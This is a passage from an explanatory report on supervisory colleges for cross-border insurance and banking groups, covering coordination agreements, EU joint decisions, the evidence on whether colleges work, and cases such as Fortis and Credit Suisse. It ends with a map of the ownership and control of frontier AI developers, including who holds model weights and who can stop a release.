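The FSA then puts the arrangements into a written coordination agreement. The agreement names the members and the chair, and covers how often the college meets, how the supervisors share information, who talks to the head of the group, how the college will assess the group, and how its members will cooperate in a crisis.

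Before exchanging confidential information, the members have to check one another's secrecy laws. The easiest way is to rely on the IAIS's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, a common agreement on exchanging information. A supervisor can sign it only after the IAIS has confirmed that its laws protect confidential information strictly enough. If the island's supervisor has not signed, the other members have to assess its laws themselves and make a similar long-term agreement with it.

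The coordination agreement may bar a supervisor that fails the assessment from becoming a member. By default, the others send it only public information, although it can still send them its own. This protects the group's secrets but could hurt the islanders, because the authority responsible for a third of their policies might not learn about trouble at the Japanese parent until it became public. Even a supervisor that passes may not see everything, because each supervisor decides what confidential information to share. A member whose secrecy laws change has to tell the FSA, and the college may need to repeat the assessment.

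The workplan sets out what the college will do over the next year. The FSA drafts it with the other members' input, and the college usually discusses it at a meeting. It might include a joint inspection of the Spanish insurer, a review of cyber risk across the group and an exercise to prepare for a crisis. It gives each task a responsible supervisor and a target date. The college can also form a small team for a subject that needs special expertise.

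Much of the college's work goes into a shared assessment of the group's risks. Each host supervisor assesses its local insurer and sends the FSA whatever may be relevant to the group. The members can also agree to exchange a set of financial ratios regularly. The FSA uses all this to assess the whole group, and the members should have an opportunity to reach a consensus on that assessment.

Suppose the Spanish and American supervisors each report that their insurer has reinsured its storm losses with the same sister company. Neither supervisor finds its own insurer's amount alarming, but the FSA adds the two together and finds that the sister company could not pay both after a bad year. No single host supervisor could have found this from its own insurer's accounts.

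### Where the group ORSA comes in

The shared assessment is the supervisors' view of the group's risks, while the group ORSA is the group's own view. A college can learn a lot by comparing the two. For example, if the Japanese group's ORSA assumes that the sister company can pay every claim, the college can use the FSA's sum to challenge that assumption.

The international standards do not give the ORSA a fixed place in the cycle, and the 2021 paper on colleges does not mention it. The closest link is that the IAIS expects the colleges of internationally active groups to discuss at least corporate governance, enterprise risk management, the main risks and transactions within the group, its financial position and its regulatory capital. The ORSA probably belongs under enterprise risk management, but the group-wide supervisor decides how much of it the other members see.

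The connection is closer under Solvency II, because the group supervisor must consult the college before allowing a single ORSA document. In the United States, some information goes the other way, because Form F covers concerns that a college has raised. The lead state should therefore learn of them even if it missed the meeting.

### The meeting and its follow-up

Most colleges meet at least once a year, and those for larger or more complex groups often meet twice, once in person and once online. Colleges can also hold extra meetings if something important happens to the group. Revisions to the NAIC's model holding company act allow state commissioners to take part in colleges for groups that own insurers in their states.

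The group-wide supervisor decides whether to invite the group's senior managers to part of the meeting. If it does, it tells them what it wants to discuss and acts as their point of contact. In the example, the managers might present the group's plans and then explain why so much reinsurance goes through one sister company. All the supervisors hear the same answer and can question it together. The IAIS advises leaving enough time for questions, because a long presentation could easily fill the session.

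The meeting should end with conclusions on the topics discussed, the main results of the risk assessment and a list of follow-up actions. The group-wide supervisor may then write to the group about the college's concerns and possible improvements. The supervisor should also arrange regular reviews of how well the college is working.

Follow-up matters because a supervisor can raise a problem without anyone taking charge of it, as happened after Texas regulators raised one at AIG's college in 2007. A workplan with a name and a date beside each task makes such a lapse easier to notice.

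### What members can and can't make one another do

According to the IAIS, the coordination agreement creates no legally enforceable obligations between supervisors, and each remains responsible for its own decisions under its own law. Some jurisdictions require their supervisors to have such an agreement, but the other members still cannot enforce its terms.

In the example, the FSA might want the Spanish insurer to reinsure elsewhere. It can try to persuade the Spanish supervisor, and it may be able to act through the Japanese parent, which controls the insurer. But it can't order the insurer to do so directly. Nor can the Spanish supervisor make the FSA require the parent to put more capital into the sister company.

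Under ICP 25, the group-wide supervisor should "strive to act with the consensus" of the other supervisors. ICP 25 does not provide for a vote, but the group-wide supervisor makes the final decision on which companies belong to the group.

The arrangement is voluntary for good reasons. Legislatures gave each supervisor its duties, and it can't sign them away. A binding agreement would probably need legislation in every country involved, which would leave many groups without a college for years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, also warns that an overly prescriptive agreement can limit what supervisors can tell one another. The drawback of a voluntary arrangement is that the group-wide supervisor is responsible for a result it can't always bring about.

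### Binding decisions in the European Union

The European Union has gone further, especially for banks. Its framework for colleges, covered in an annex to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), is legally binding on supervisors throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). These colleges help supervisors reach joint decisions on how much capital and liquidity a particular bank needs beyond the general minimum.

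Directive 2013/36/EU requires the home supervisor to set up a college, and Article 113 sets out the procedure for joint decisions. Suppose a large bank in the euro area owns a bank in Poland. The home supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB thinks the Polish bank needs capital equal to 13 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and the Polish supervisor wants 15 percent. Both positions are understandable, because capital held in Poland protects Polish depositors first, while capital held by the parent can go wherever the group needs it.

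When the ECB leads a bank's supervisory college, it sends the other supervisors a report on the group's risks. They and the ECB then have four months to agree on how much capital the group must hold, and all of them must apply what they agree.

If they can't agree, either can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA's counterpart for banks, before the four months are over. The supervisors must then defer their own decisions. The EBA has a month to decide, and its decision is binding.

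If nobody refers the dispute, the ECB sets the requirement for the group and the Polish supervisor sets the one for the Polish bank, each after considering the other's views. The Polish supervisor would get its 15 percent. The outcome is much the same as in a voluntary college, except that both supervisors must examine the same report and negotiate against a deadline. How much EU law adds to a voluntary college therefore depends heavily on whether a supervisor is willing to refer a dispute with a colleague to the EBA.

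These procedures don't bind supervisors outside the European Economic Area. If the bank also had a large subsidiary in Brazil, the ECB could invite the Brazilian supervisor to take part, provided all the EU members of the college agreed that Brazil's confidentiality rules were equivalent to theirs. The Basel Committee says that such a supervisor can contribute to the group's risk assessment and to the discussion of capital. The supervisor remains free to set its own capital requirement for the local bank.

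Solvency II likewise requires colleges for cross-border insurance groups and makes EIOPA a member of them. It has no annual joint decision on capital, and the closest equivalent is the approval of a group's internal model for calculating its capital requirement. The supervisors concerned have six months to reach a joint decision, and any of them can refer a disagreement to EIOPA during that time. If they don't agree and nobody refers the matter, the group supervisor decides for everyone. An insurance host supervisor is therefore in a weaker position than the Polish bank supervisor, although it can demand extra capital if the approved model fits its local insurer badly.

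### The Basel principles for banking colleges

Outside Europe, banking colleges are mostly as voluntary as insurance ones. The Basel Committee first published good practice principles for them in 2010 and replaced them in 2014 after some years of experience. Its current text, *Supervisory colleges* (2026), keeps the same seven principles, which cover a college's objectives, its structure, information-sharing, communication channels, collaborative work, dealings with the bank and crisis preparation. Colleges "generally are not intended to be decision-making bodies", and members who share out the work keep all their own responsibilities.

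The home supervisor, which oversees the bank on a consolidated basis, has more control over membership than its counterpart in insurance. It designs the college and selects the host supervisors, considering how much each local business matters to the bank and to the host country. It can set up a single college, or a small core college alongside a "universal" one for wider information-sharing. The core college may consist of only two supervisors. It usually receives more detailed information, and may be the only one to receive the bank's capital and liquidity plans.

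The Basel Committee acknowledges that a larger college may share less information, but keeping it small leaves out some host supervisors, perhaps including one with a bank that is minor for the group but vital to the local economy. The home supervisor should be open about its membership criteria, explain an exclusion if the host asks, and consider other ways of sharing information with that host.

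The principles list information that members might exchange, such as risk assessments, stress test results, strategic plans and actions taken against the bank. Members can also run stress tests together or jointly review the models the bank uses to calculate its capital. As in insurance, the supervisors may invite the bank's managers to part of a meeting.

The 2010 version had an eighth principle on threats to the financial system as a whole. The Basel Committee removed it in 2014 and spread its content among the other principles, because it had never meant colleges to be the main forum for discussing such threats. A college concentrates on one bank, so other bodies have to consider what happens if several banks get into trouble at once.

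### Crisis management groups

A college supervises a group that is still operating normally. If the group might fail, a crisis management group takes over much of the coordination. This body also includes resolution authorities, the agencies that restructure or wind down failing financial firms.

A crisis management group mainly prepares for emergencies. A recovery plan describes how the firm could rescue itself, for example by selling a subsidiary. A resolution plan describes how the authorities would handle its failure while keeping essential services running. For the most important banks, the crisis management group normally leads on resolution plans, while who coordinates recovery plans varies by country. Banks without such a group rely on their college to prepare for emergencies.

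Internationally active insurance groups must also have a crisis management group. The college can serve as this group if its agreement covers recovery and resolution and the right authorities are members. But many supervisors have not yet fully implemented the standards on crisis preparation. The IAIS's *Report on the 2025 Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment* (2026) examined six jurisdictions against its standards on crisis management, recovery and resolution, and only 23 percent of the ratings were "observed", the highest grade.

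The Basel Committee concedes that it is not always clear when a college should hand over to the crisis management group. The home supervisor has to judge this from the bank's condition, and may have only days to do so if events move as fast as they did at AIG. The two bodies may also have different members, so a host supervisor in the college could be left out of the group that plans for a failure. The home supervisor should keep such hosts informed if a crisis could affect them significantly, and should outline the plans to them where possible.

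| | Insurance colleges under IAIS standards | Banking colleges under the Basel principles | EU colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Supervisors of the group's insurers and important branches, and sometimes of its other important companies | Host supervisors chosen by the home supervisor, often with a smaller core | EU supervisors of the group's subsidiaries, the EBA or EIOPA, and non-EU supervisors by invitation |
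| Output | A shared risk assessment, a workplan and follow-up actions | A shared understanding of the bank's risks, and coordinated reviews | The same kinds of work, plus joint decisions on a bank's capital and liquidity or an insurance group's internal model |
| Binding force | None between supervisors | Generally none | Joint decisions bind supervisors in the European Economic Area |
| Dispute settlement | Discussion, with the group-wide supervisor deciding which companies are in the group | Discussion, with no formal procedure | Referral to the EBA or EIOPA, which can make a binding decision |

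## Have supervisory colleges worked?

A college can help its members learn more about a group, form a better joint view of its risks, or make better decisions when the group gets into trouble. There is fair evidence that colleges have improved the flow of information and some evidence that they have improved joint assessment. The evidence that they have improved decisions in a crisis is much weaker. Almost all of it concerns banks.

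*Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (2025), a literature review published by the Basel Committee, defines effective supervision as promptly assessing a bank's risks, identifying serious weaknesses, and using the supervisor's powers to get the bank to fix them in time. By this definition, a college could circulate excellent reports and still be ineffective if no one acted on them.

The main official evidence comes from two surveys of supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) drew on 13 presentations by supervisors from the Americas, Europe and Asia about colleges they led or attended. The supervisors identified persistent problems with sharing information, assessing risk together and preparing for a crisis. The Committee's 2017 report of the same title followed these up with detailed questionnaires.

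Both reports mostly record what supervisors thought of their own work. The 2015 exercise gathered the views of supervisors rather than banks, and it was not meant to evaluate individual colleges.

### Information

By March 2015 every bank that regulators considered important to the global financial system had a college, except two with little business outside their home region. Supervisors generally agreed that members were sharing more information than before. One home supervisor had given its wider college mostly public information for years, even though the members had signed confidentiality agreements. Host supervisors eventually said they learned very little from it, and the home supervisor began to share more.

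The agreements were evidently not enough in that case. The Basel Committee also heard of rare cases in which supervisors withheld information despite a signed agreement to share it. It concluded that trust mattered at least as much as legal arrangements, and advised supervisors to send the same people to each meeting where possible.

Host supervisors outside the core college often wanted to know what it had discussed, and one home supervisor held breakfast briefings for them. Members exchanged most of their information just before and after meetings, so a host's information could be months old when a problem arose.

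In 2017 supervisors reported further improvement. Home supervisors were more enthusiastic than hosts, which is unsurprising because they were largely rating information they had supplied themselves. Supervisors still hesitated to answer requests that came without a clear reason, and the Basel Committee described the remaining legal obstacles as "real or perceived".

### Joint assessment

The vast majority of home supervisors in the 2017 survey said their colleges carried out some form of coordinated risk assessment. This could be a discussion at a meeting, a joint inspection, or the formal assessment that EU law requires before a joint decision on capital. Home supervisors found it useful to learn how local subsidiaries applied the group's policies.

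One college studied a bank's internal audit, the department that checks the bank's own controls. The home supervisor sent the core members a list of questions before their meeting. At the meeting, the bank's chief auditor gave a presentation, and the supervisors discussed it in private and left with a revised list of questions for the next meeting. A host supervisor could then examine its local bank knowing what head office and the other hosts had said.

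Supervisors also reported many practical difficulties. They used different accounting standards, risk categories and timetables, and some struggled with the college's working language. Several hosts wanted the assessment to cover more risks, such as misconduct and money laundering. Hosts were unsure how much their contributions had affected the result.

In 2015 the Basel Committee judged that the EU's joint assessments and decisions had worked well within Europe. Some supervisors from outside the EU contributed voluntarily, but many did not, including some responsible for significant parts of a group. The Committee thought joint decisions on capital were probably unrealistic without a common legal framework.

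These findings show that joint assessment takes place and that supervisors value it. Neither report tested whether joint assessment is more accurate, which would require comparing colleges' assessments with what later happened to the banks.

### Preparing for a crisis

Supervisors found this the hardest of the Basel principles to put into practice. In an emergency they have to act fast and keep their plans secret, which makes it harder to inform a college. The rise of crisis management groups also made the colleges' role less clear.

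By 2017 most supervisors thought their colleges had at least partly implemented the principle, but most host supervisors described their own contribution to crisis discussions as limited or nonexistent. Hosts were least satisfied with home supervisors that ran a college but no crisis management group. Where a bank had both, most home supervisors had no formal procedure for passing information from one to the other.

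Host supervisors that attended every two years or less often rated colleges lower than those that attended annually. The Basel Committee suspected that irregular attendance weakened their commitment, but dissatisfied hosts may also have stopped coming every year. Some supervisors had turned down invitations because attendance is expensive.

The 2017 report recommends a range of practices, from which supervisors can choose:

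- Before a meeting, the home supervisor asks hosts for their priorities, circulates the agenda early and explains what it needs from them.
- At the meeting, members compare their plans and look for work they could do together.
- Afterwards, the home supervisor circulates the main conclusions and explains how hosts' contributions affected the assessment.
- Between meetings, members report serious problems as soon as practical, and the home supervisor also updates hosts outside the college.
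- For emergencies, home supervisors write procedures for sharing information between the college and the crisis management group.

The Basel Committee still lists this report as current. Its recommendations would help with misunderstandings and poor organisation, but they would do less when supervisors understand one another and want different things.

### Conflicting incentives

A national supervisor answers to its own government and protects its own country's depositors or policyholders. A bank's home supervisor may therefore wait too long to close it if its failure would mostly hurt people abroad.

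Suppose a troubled bank has a small business at home and a large one abroad. If the home supervisor closes it now, the losses will be 10 at home and 20 abroad. If the supervisor waits, the bank is equally likely to recover fully or to fail with much larger losses.

| | Loss at home | Loss abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the bank now | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait, and the bank recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
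| Wait, and the bank fails | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Average result of waiting | 8 | 30 | 38 |

Closing the bank is better overall, but waiting is better for the home country. A college could give every supervisor this table without changing the home supervisor's preference.

Host supervisors have the opposite temptation, to lock capital into the local subsidiary. Suppose a parent needs 15 units of capital to survive, and its subsidiaries in two host countries each have 10 to spare. Neither can rescue the parent alone. If one host supervisor expects the other to refuse, it has good reason to refuse too, because its 10 would leave the country and the parent would fail anyway. A college could help here if each host believed the other's promise to release the capital.

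*Cross border banking supervision* (D'Hulster 2011), a World Bank working paper, argued that good practice in colleges cannot resolve these conflicts. D'Hulster wanted policymakers to reconsider how home and host supervisors divide their tasks, and to settle crisis management and the treatment of failing banks at the same time. In the published version, she concluded from the 2008 crisis that supervisors ignored how their decisions affected other countries. Hosts whose banking systems belonged largely to foreign groups were particularly exposed.

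There is some evidence that regulators delayed intervening in cross-border banks during the crisis. According to Beck and colleagues' summary of Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2013), regulators intervened later, when a bank was already in worse condition, if it had more foreign investments and foreign debt funding.

A central authority with the final decision would still depend on local supervisors for information. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2020) models such a system. When the central and local supervisors have fairly similar aims, centralisation makes the local supervisor inspect more and the bank take less risk, but it has the opposite effects when they disagree strongly. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that making decisions binding could worsen the information they are based on.

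### Measuring the effect on banks

The most extensive statistical study is *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2022), in which Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner collected agreements between supervisors in 93 countries and tested whether banks were safer when these agreements covered more of their foreign business.

In the working-paper version, the data run from 1995 to 2013 and include 197 banking groups. For each group, Beck and colleagues calculated the share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets in countries whose supervisor had an agreement with the home supervisor. They compared this share with the group's Z-score, a measure of its distance from insolvency:

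Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank has equity worth 7 percent of its assets and earns a 1 percent return on those assets, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Its Z-score is 8, which means its return would have to fall by eight standard deviations to wipe out its equity.

When the covered share rose by one standard deviation, about 45 percentage points, the Z-score was 24 percent higher. The example bank's score would rise from 8 to about 9.9. Most of the improvement came from steadier profits. The levels of profits and capital, which make up the numerator of the formula, did not change significantly, so in the example the variation in the bank's return would fall from 1 percentage point to about 0.8.

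The average combines very different results for smaller and larger banks. The Z-score was 53 percent higher for the smaller half of the sample, while the larger half showed no significant benefit. Beck and colleagues think complexity is the likely reason, because cooperation also had no effect on groups with many subsidiaries. Colleges matter most for the largest banks, which pose the greatest danger to financial stability, according to a VoxEU column on the research.

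This association does not show that cooperation made the banks safer. Supervisors may sign agreements because a bank looks fragile, which would hide some of the benefit, or they may improve domestic supervision at the same time, which would exaggerate it. To address this, Beck and colleagues predicted cooperation from how similarly two countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly, assuming that voting similarity affects bank safety only through cooperation. The association remained, with a p-value of 0.052. But countries that vote alike may also have similar laws and closer economic ties, which could affect banks directly. Beck and colleagues do not claim conclusive evidence of causation.

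The study also provides little evidence about colleges in particular, because its main estimates do not separate the effect of a college from that of a simple memorandum on sharing information. The agreements it covers range from such memoranda to a common supervisor. Of the 441 pairs of countries whose agreements could be classified, 220 had a college as their closest form of cooperation.

### Risk that moves elsewhere

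Cooperation can also push risk into countries that have no agreement. *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) gives the example of the Royal Bank of Scotland, which had subsidiaries in nine countries. In 2008 the United Kingdom had a cooperation agreement with only one of them, Mexico. In 2009 it signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. The share of the bank's foreign subsidiary assets covered by agreements, excluding the Argentine subsidiary, rose from 0.1 to 93 percent. If those agreements made it harder to take risks in Poland, the bank had a reason to take more in Argentina, which still had no agreement.

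They tested this on 113 banking groups with 663 foreign subsidiaries. The strictest test compared subsidiaries in the same host country whose parents shared a home country. Their banking groups had businesses in different places, so a new agreement elsewhere could affect one group much more than another. This comparison rules out many alternative explanations, including a boom in the host country or a change in the home country's rules.

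A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage elsewhere in the group increased a subsidiary's lending by 20 percent on average, and the subsidiary also relied more on borrowed money. The effect was weaker if the subsidiary's own supervisor had agreements with the home supervisor or with supervisors in the group's other countries. The published article, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), puts the average distortion in a country's foreign lending at 21 percent.

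This is better causal evidence than the Z-score comparison, but it is evidence of a side effect. It supports including more countries in a college, or at least consulting those left out. The 2022 paper's term for this is "cooperating on cooperation".

The borrowers in those countries may benefit. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*, found that firms received larger and cheaper loans when agreements covered more of the lender's business elsewhere. Borrowers later invested more and earned higher profits. The firms that gained most were relatively safe or already customers, which is somewhat at odds with the 2022 paper, where the shift was strongest for riskier loans. But even if its borrowers are safe, a subsidiary can be in more danger if it lends much more without adding capital.

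### Three failures

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, ran short of cash in September 2008. Its Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years, but they differed over how urgent the problem was. On 28 September, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into the group, each supporting the bank in its own country. The rescue failed, and on 3 October the Dutch government agreed to buy the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Belgium then took over the rest of the bank and arranged to sell most of it to BNP Paribas.

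Fortis shows that even when supervisors know each other and share information, their countries may not reach a joint decision once governments have to pay. No agreement between supervisors could have removed the ministers' need to justify the cost to their own taxpayers. Fortis failed before the first Basel principles on colleges, however, so it does not test those principles.

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, is a better test because it had a college, according to the Basel Committee's 2015 list. Its weaknesses were well known. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had repeatedly brought enforcement proceedings against it, and customers withdrew more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. The authorities had also prepared a plan for winding it down, but in March 2023 the Swiss government and its agencies instead arranged a takeover by UBS, another Swiss bank, with public support.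 FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses.

American and British authorities publicly welcomed the takeover, and countries did not openly rush to seize local assets as they had at Fortis. Cooperation seems to have been better this time, although the public record doesn't show how much the college contributed. But years of supervision had not fixed the bank, and the Swiss authorities made the final choice themselves, as a home supervisor can in any voluntary college.

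Euroins Romania, a large motor insurer, belonged to a Bulgarian group and relied partly on reinsurance from a company in that group. The Romanian supervisor decided that the insurer was seriously short of capital and withdrew its licence in March 2023. The group rejected this. EIOPA examined the insurer's reserves and reinsurance, and its findings broadly supported the Romanian supervisor.

A college should be able to settle early whether internal reinsurance removes risk from a subsidiary. In this case the Romanian supervisor settled the question with its own licensing powers, over the group's objections. That may have been the right decision for Romanian drivers, but it is weak evidence that colleges work. A host supervisor that had relied entirely on the group's view would have been worse off.

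### The hidden successes

Defenders of colleges object that failures are public while successes are confidential. If a college persuades a bank to sell a dangerous investment, outsiders may never hear about it. This is a good reason not to judge colleges by three cases that became known because something went wrong.

But secrecy can also hide failures, such as when a college misses a risk but the group doesn't collapse, or when members raise a concern that nobody follows up. The public knows what Texas regulators told AIG's college in 2007 because the company later needed a rescue and official inquiries examined it.

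The argument is also weaker against evidence that doesn't come from headlines. Supervisors, who could describe their successes anonymously to the Basel Committee, reported plenty of progress on information sharing and joint work, but on crises they mostly described contact lists, plans and assigned roles. The statistical studies cover banks that stayed healthy as well as those that got into trouble, and they found no significant benefit for larger banks.

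No study has isolated the effect of a college on how supervisors act in a crisis, or shown that a group with a college fares better than a similar group without one. Nearly every very large international bank has a college, so there are few without one to compare them with. There is even less evidence for insurers.

Researchers might learn whether colleges work by comparing host supervisors that only just qualify for a core college with those that narrowly miss out. They could look at how soon each group learned of a problem and what it did next. The membership records and supervisory files they would need are currently confidential, so supervisors would have to carry out the study themselves or give researchers access.

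## Which companies stand behind a frontier AI developer?

Supervisors map an insurance group before they assess it, listing its companies and working out who controls them. A map of a frontier AI developer also has to show who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. One company may train it, another may host it (run it in its data centres), and a third may sell it to customers. These companies need not belong to the same group.

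OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on outside investors and suppliers. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to use.

### OpenAI

A nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The foundation kept control in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This type of for-profit company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, and it will receive more if OpenAI Group reaches a certain valuation.

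Microsoft came out of the same restructuring with a 27 percent stake worth around $135 billion, Fortune (2025) reported on 28 October. Those figures imply that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion and that the foundation owned about 26 percent. The foundation controlled OpenAI and Microsoft did not, although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (2026) still gave Microsoft's stake as 27 percent in June 2026, but the figure came from Microsoft's disclosure of the restructuring. Any shares OpenAI has sold since the restructuring could have changed it.

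Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI matter at least as much as its shares in the company. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. It lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI has told investors its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

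The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee is close to a group-wide risk committee, although its independence from the business is harder to judge. PitchBook (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

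Outsiders still can't see much of this structure in detail. The foundation has a warrant, a right to receive more shares, but PitchBook found no disclosure of how many. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it has since postponed to 2027.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has disclosed far more because its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of control. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, four out of seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The second is a company owned by the seven co-founders, which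 holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

An American insurance regulator would have trouble naming Anthropic's ultimate controlling person. The trust chooses most of the board, but the founders can win almost any other shareholder vote. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will gain power once enough founders have left. The trust does not manage daily operations (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If it objected to a new model, it would probably have to replace directors, and the model could be released before it had done so.

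Amazon and Google own large non-voting stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic's filing of 17 November 2026 estimated that Amazon would hold 14.7 percent after the listing and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic later sold more shares than planned, so the final percentages may be slightly lower. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 percent, but it has chosen to keep a contractual limit on its ownership.

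Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the limits at 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. Amazon's reported stake is already above 12 percent, so the limit presumably uses a different measure. Because the shares carry no votes, the American 10 percent presumption of control would probably not apply to either company, and a regulator would have to look for influence in their contracts.

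Under those contracts, Anthropic has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It has committed a further $44.9 billion to Microsoft on the same basis. All three companies also sell Claude through their cloud businesses and offer models that compete with it. Their cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest.

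Anthropic published a list of its subsidiaries and many of its contracts with the prospectus, but it blacked out large parts of the contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the missing details include computing prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's funding. An outsider can therefore see that Google's money depends on Anthropic's sales, but not how fast Anthropic has to grow to get it.

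### Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind is the simplest case. It is part of Google, which Alphabet owns, and it trains the Gemini models that Google hosts and sells. Its headquarters are in London, so its American parent controls important work abroad. Alphabet's managers have authority over every stage from training to sale and could stop a release anywhere in the group.

Alphabet, through Google, owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing, sells Anthropic's model and competes with it. Microsoft has similar links to OpenAI and Anthropic. It holds a stake in OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that it committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. A map of only each developer's own group would leave out all these links.

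xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, and also goes by the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI's earlier history is a reason to check a developer's legal status regularly. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but still claimed it in court a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute.

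SpaceX's AI business also supplies a competitor. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists SpaceXAI among the companies that have computing contracts with Anthropic. A serious problem in SpaceX's data centres could therefore affect two frontier developers in different corporate groups.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. The Future of Life Institute's entry on DeepSeek's corporate structure lists it only as a for-profit company. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so other companies can host, modify and sell them. It can shut down its own service but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

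| Position in November 2026, unless dated | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or controls it | OpenAI Foundation controls it; Microsoft owned 27% in October 2025 | The trust and the founders' company share control; Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%, without votes | Alphabet | SpaceX | Private company that grew out of High-Flyer |
| Who trains the models and owns the weights | OpenAI; Microsoft has access to its technology through 2032 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, within Alphabet | xAI, within SpaceX | DeepSeek, which lets others copy the weights |
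| Who hosts them | Microsoft and other cloud providers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers | Google | xAI | DeepSeek and anyone who downloads the weights |
| Who sells them | OpenAI and Microsoft | Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Google | xAI | DeepSeek and other hosts |
| Operations abroad | Irish subsidiary for European users | Irish subsidiary for European users | London headquarters | SpaceX's foreign subsidiaries, though their role in AI is unclear | Based in China; hosts elsewhere need no link to it |
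| Who can stop a release | Its managers and board, and the foundation's safety committee | Its managers and board; the trust can replace most directors | Google's and Alphabet's managers | SpaceX's managers | DeepSeek before publication, but nobody for every copy afterwards |
| What is not public | The confidential listing documents and the size of the foundation's warrant | Prices, funding targets and other blacked-out contract terms | Detailed dealings within Alphabet | Detailed dealings within SpaceX | Detailed accounts |

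### How risk passes between them

A company that owns and controls a developer can set its budget, choose its managers and decide when it releases a model. Trouble elsewhere in the group can then become a safety problem at the developer. If SpaceX needed cash after a failed rocket programme, it could cut xAI's testing or rush a product to market. Risk can also pass up to the parent, which could face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers after a serious accident involving the model.

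An investor without control cannot give such orders, but it can attach conditions to its money. Google's revenue targets give Anthropic a reason to grow quickly, and delaying a model for safety reasons could make a target harder to reach. A risk assessment should examine this pressure, even though it may never have influenced a release. The assessor would need the figures that Anthropic removed from the public contracts.

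The investor also takes on some of the developer's financial risk. Asianet Newsable calculated that, at the prices Anthropic was then proposing, Amazon's 14.7 percent stake would be worth around 5 percent of Amazon's market value. Losing the whole stake would hurt Amazon's shareholders but would not threaten the company the way Financial Products threatened AIG.

Critics call some of these investments "circular deals" because the investor gets its money back as a supplier. Suppose a cloud provider invests 20 in a developer, which then spends the 20 on the provider's computing. The provider reports 20 of sales and owns shares that cost 20, although no outside customer has paid for the model. Both entries can be correct, but if the developer doesn't attract customers, the provider's shares in it lose value at the same time as the provider's sales to it fall.

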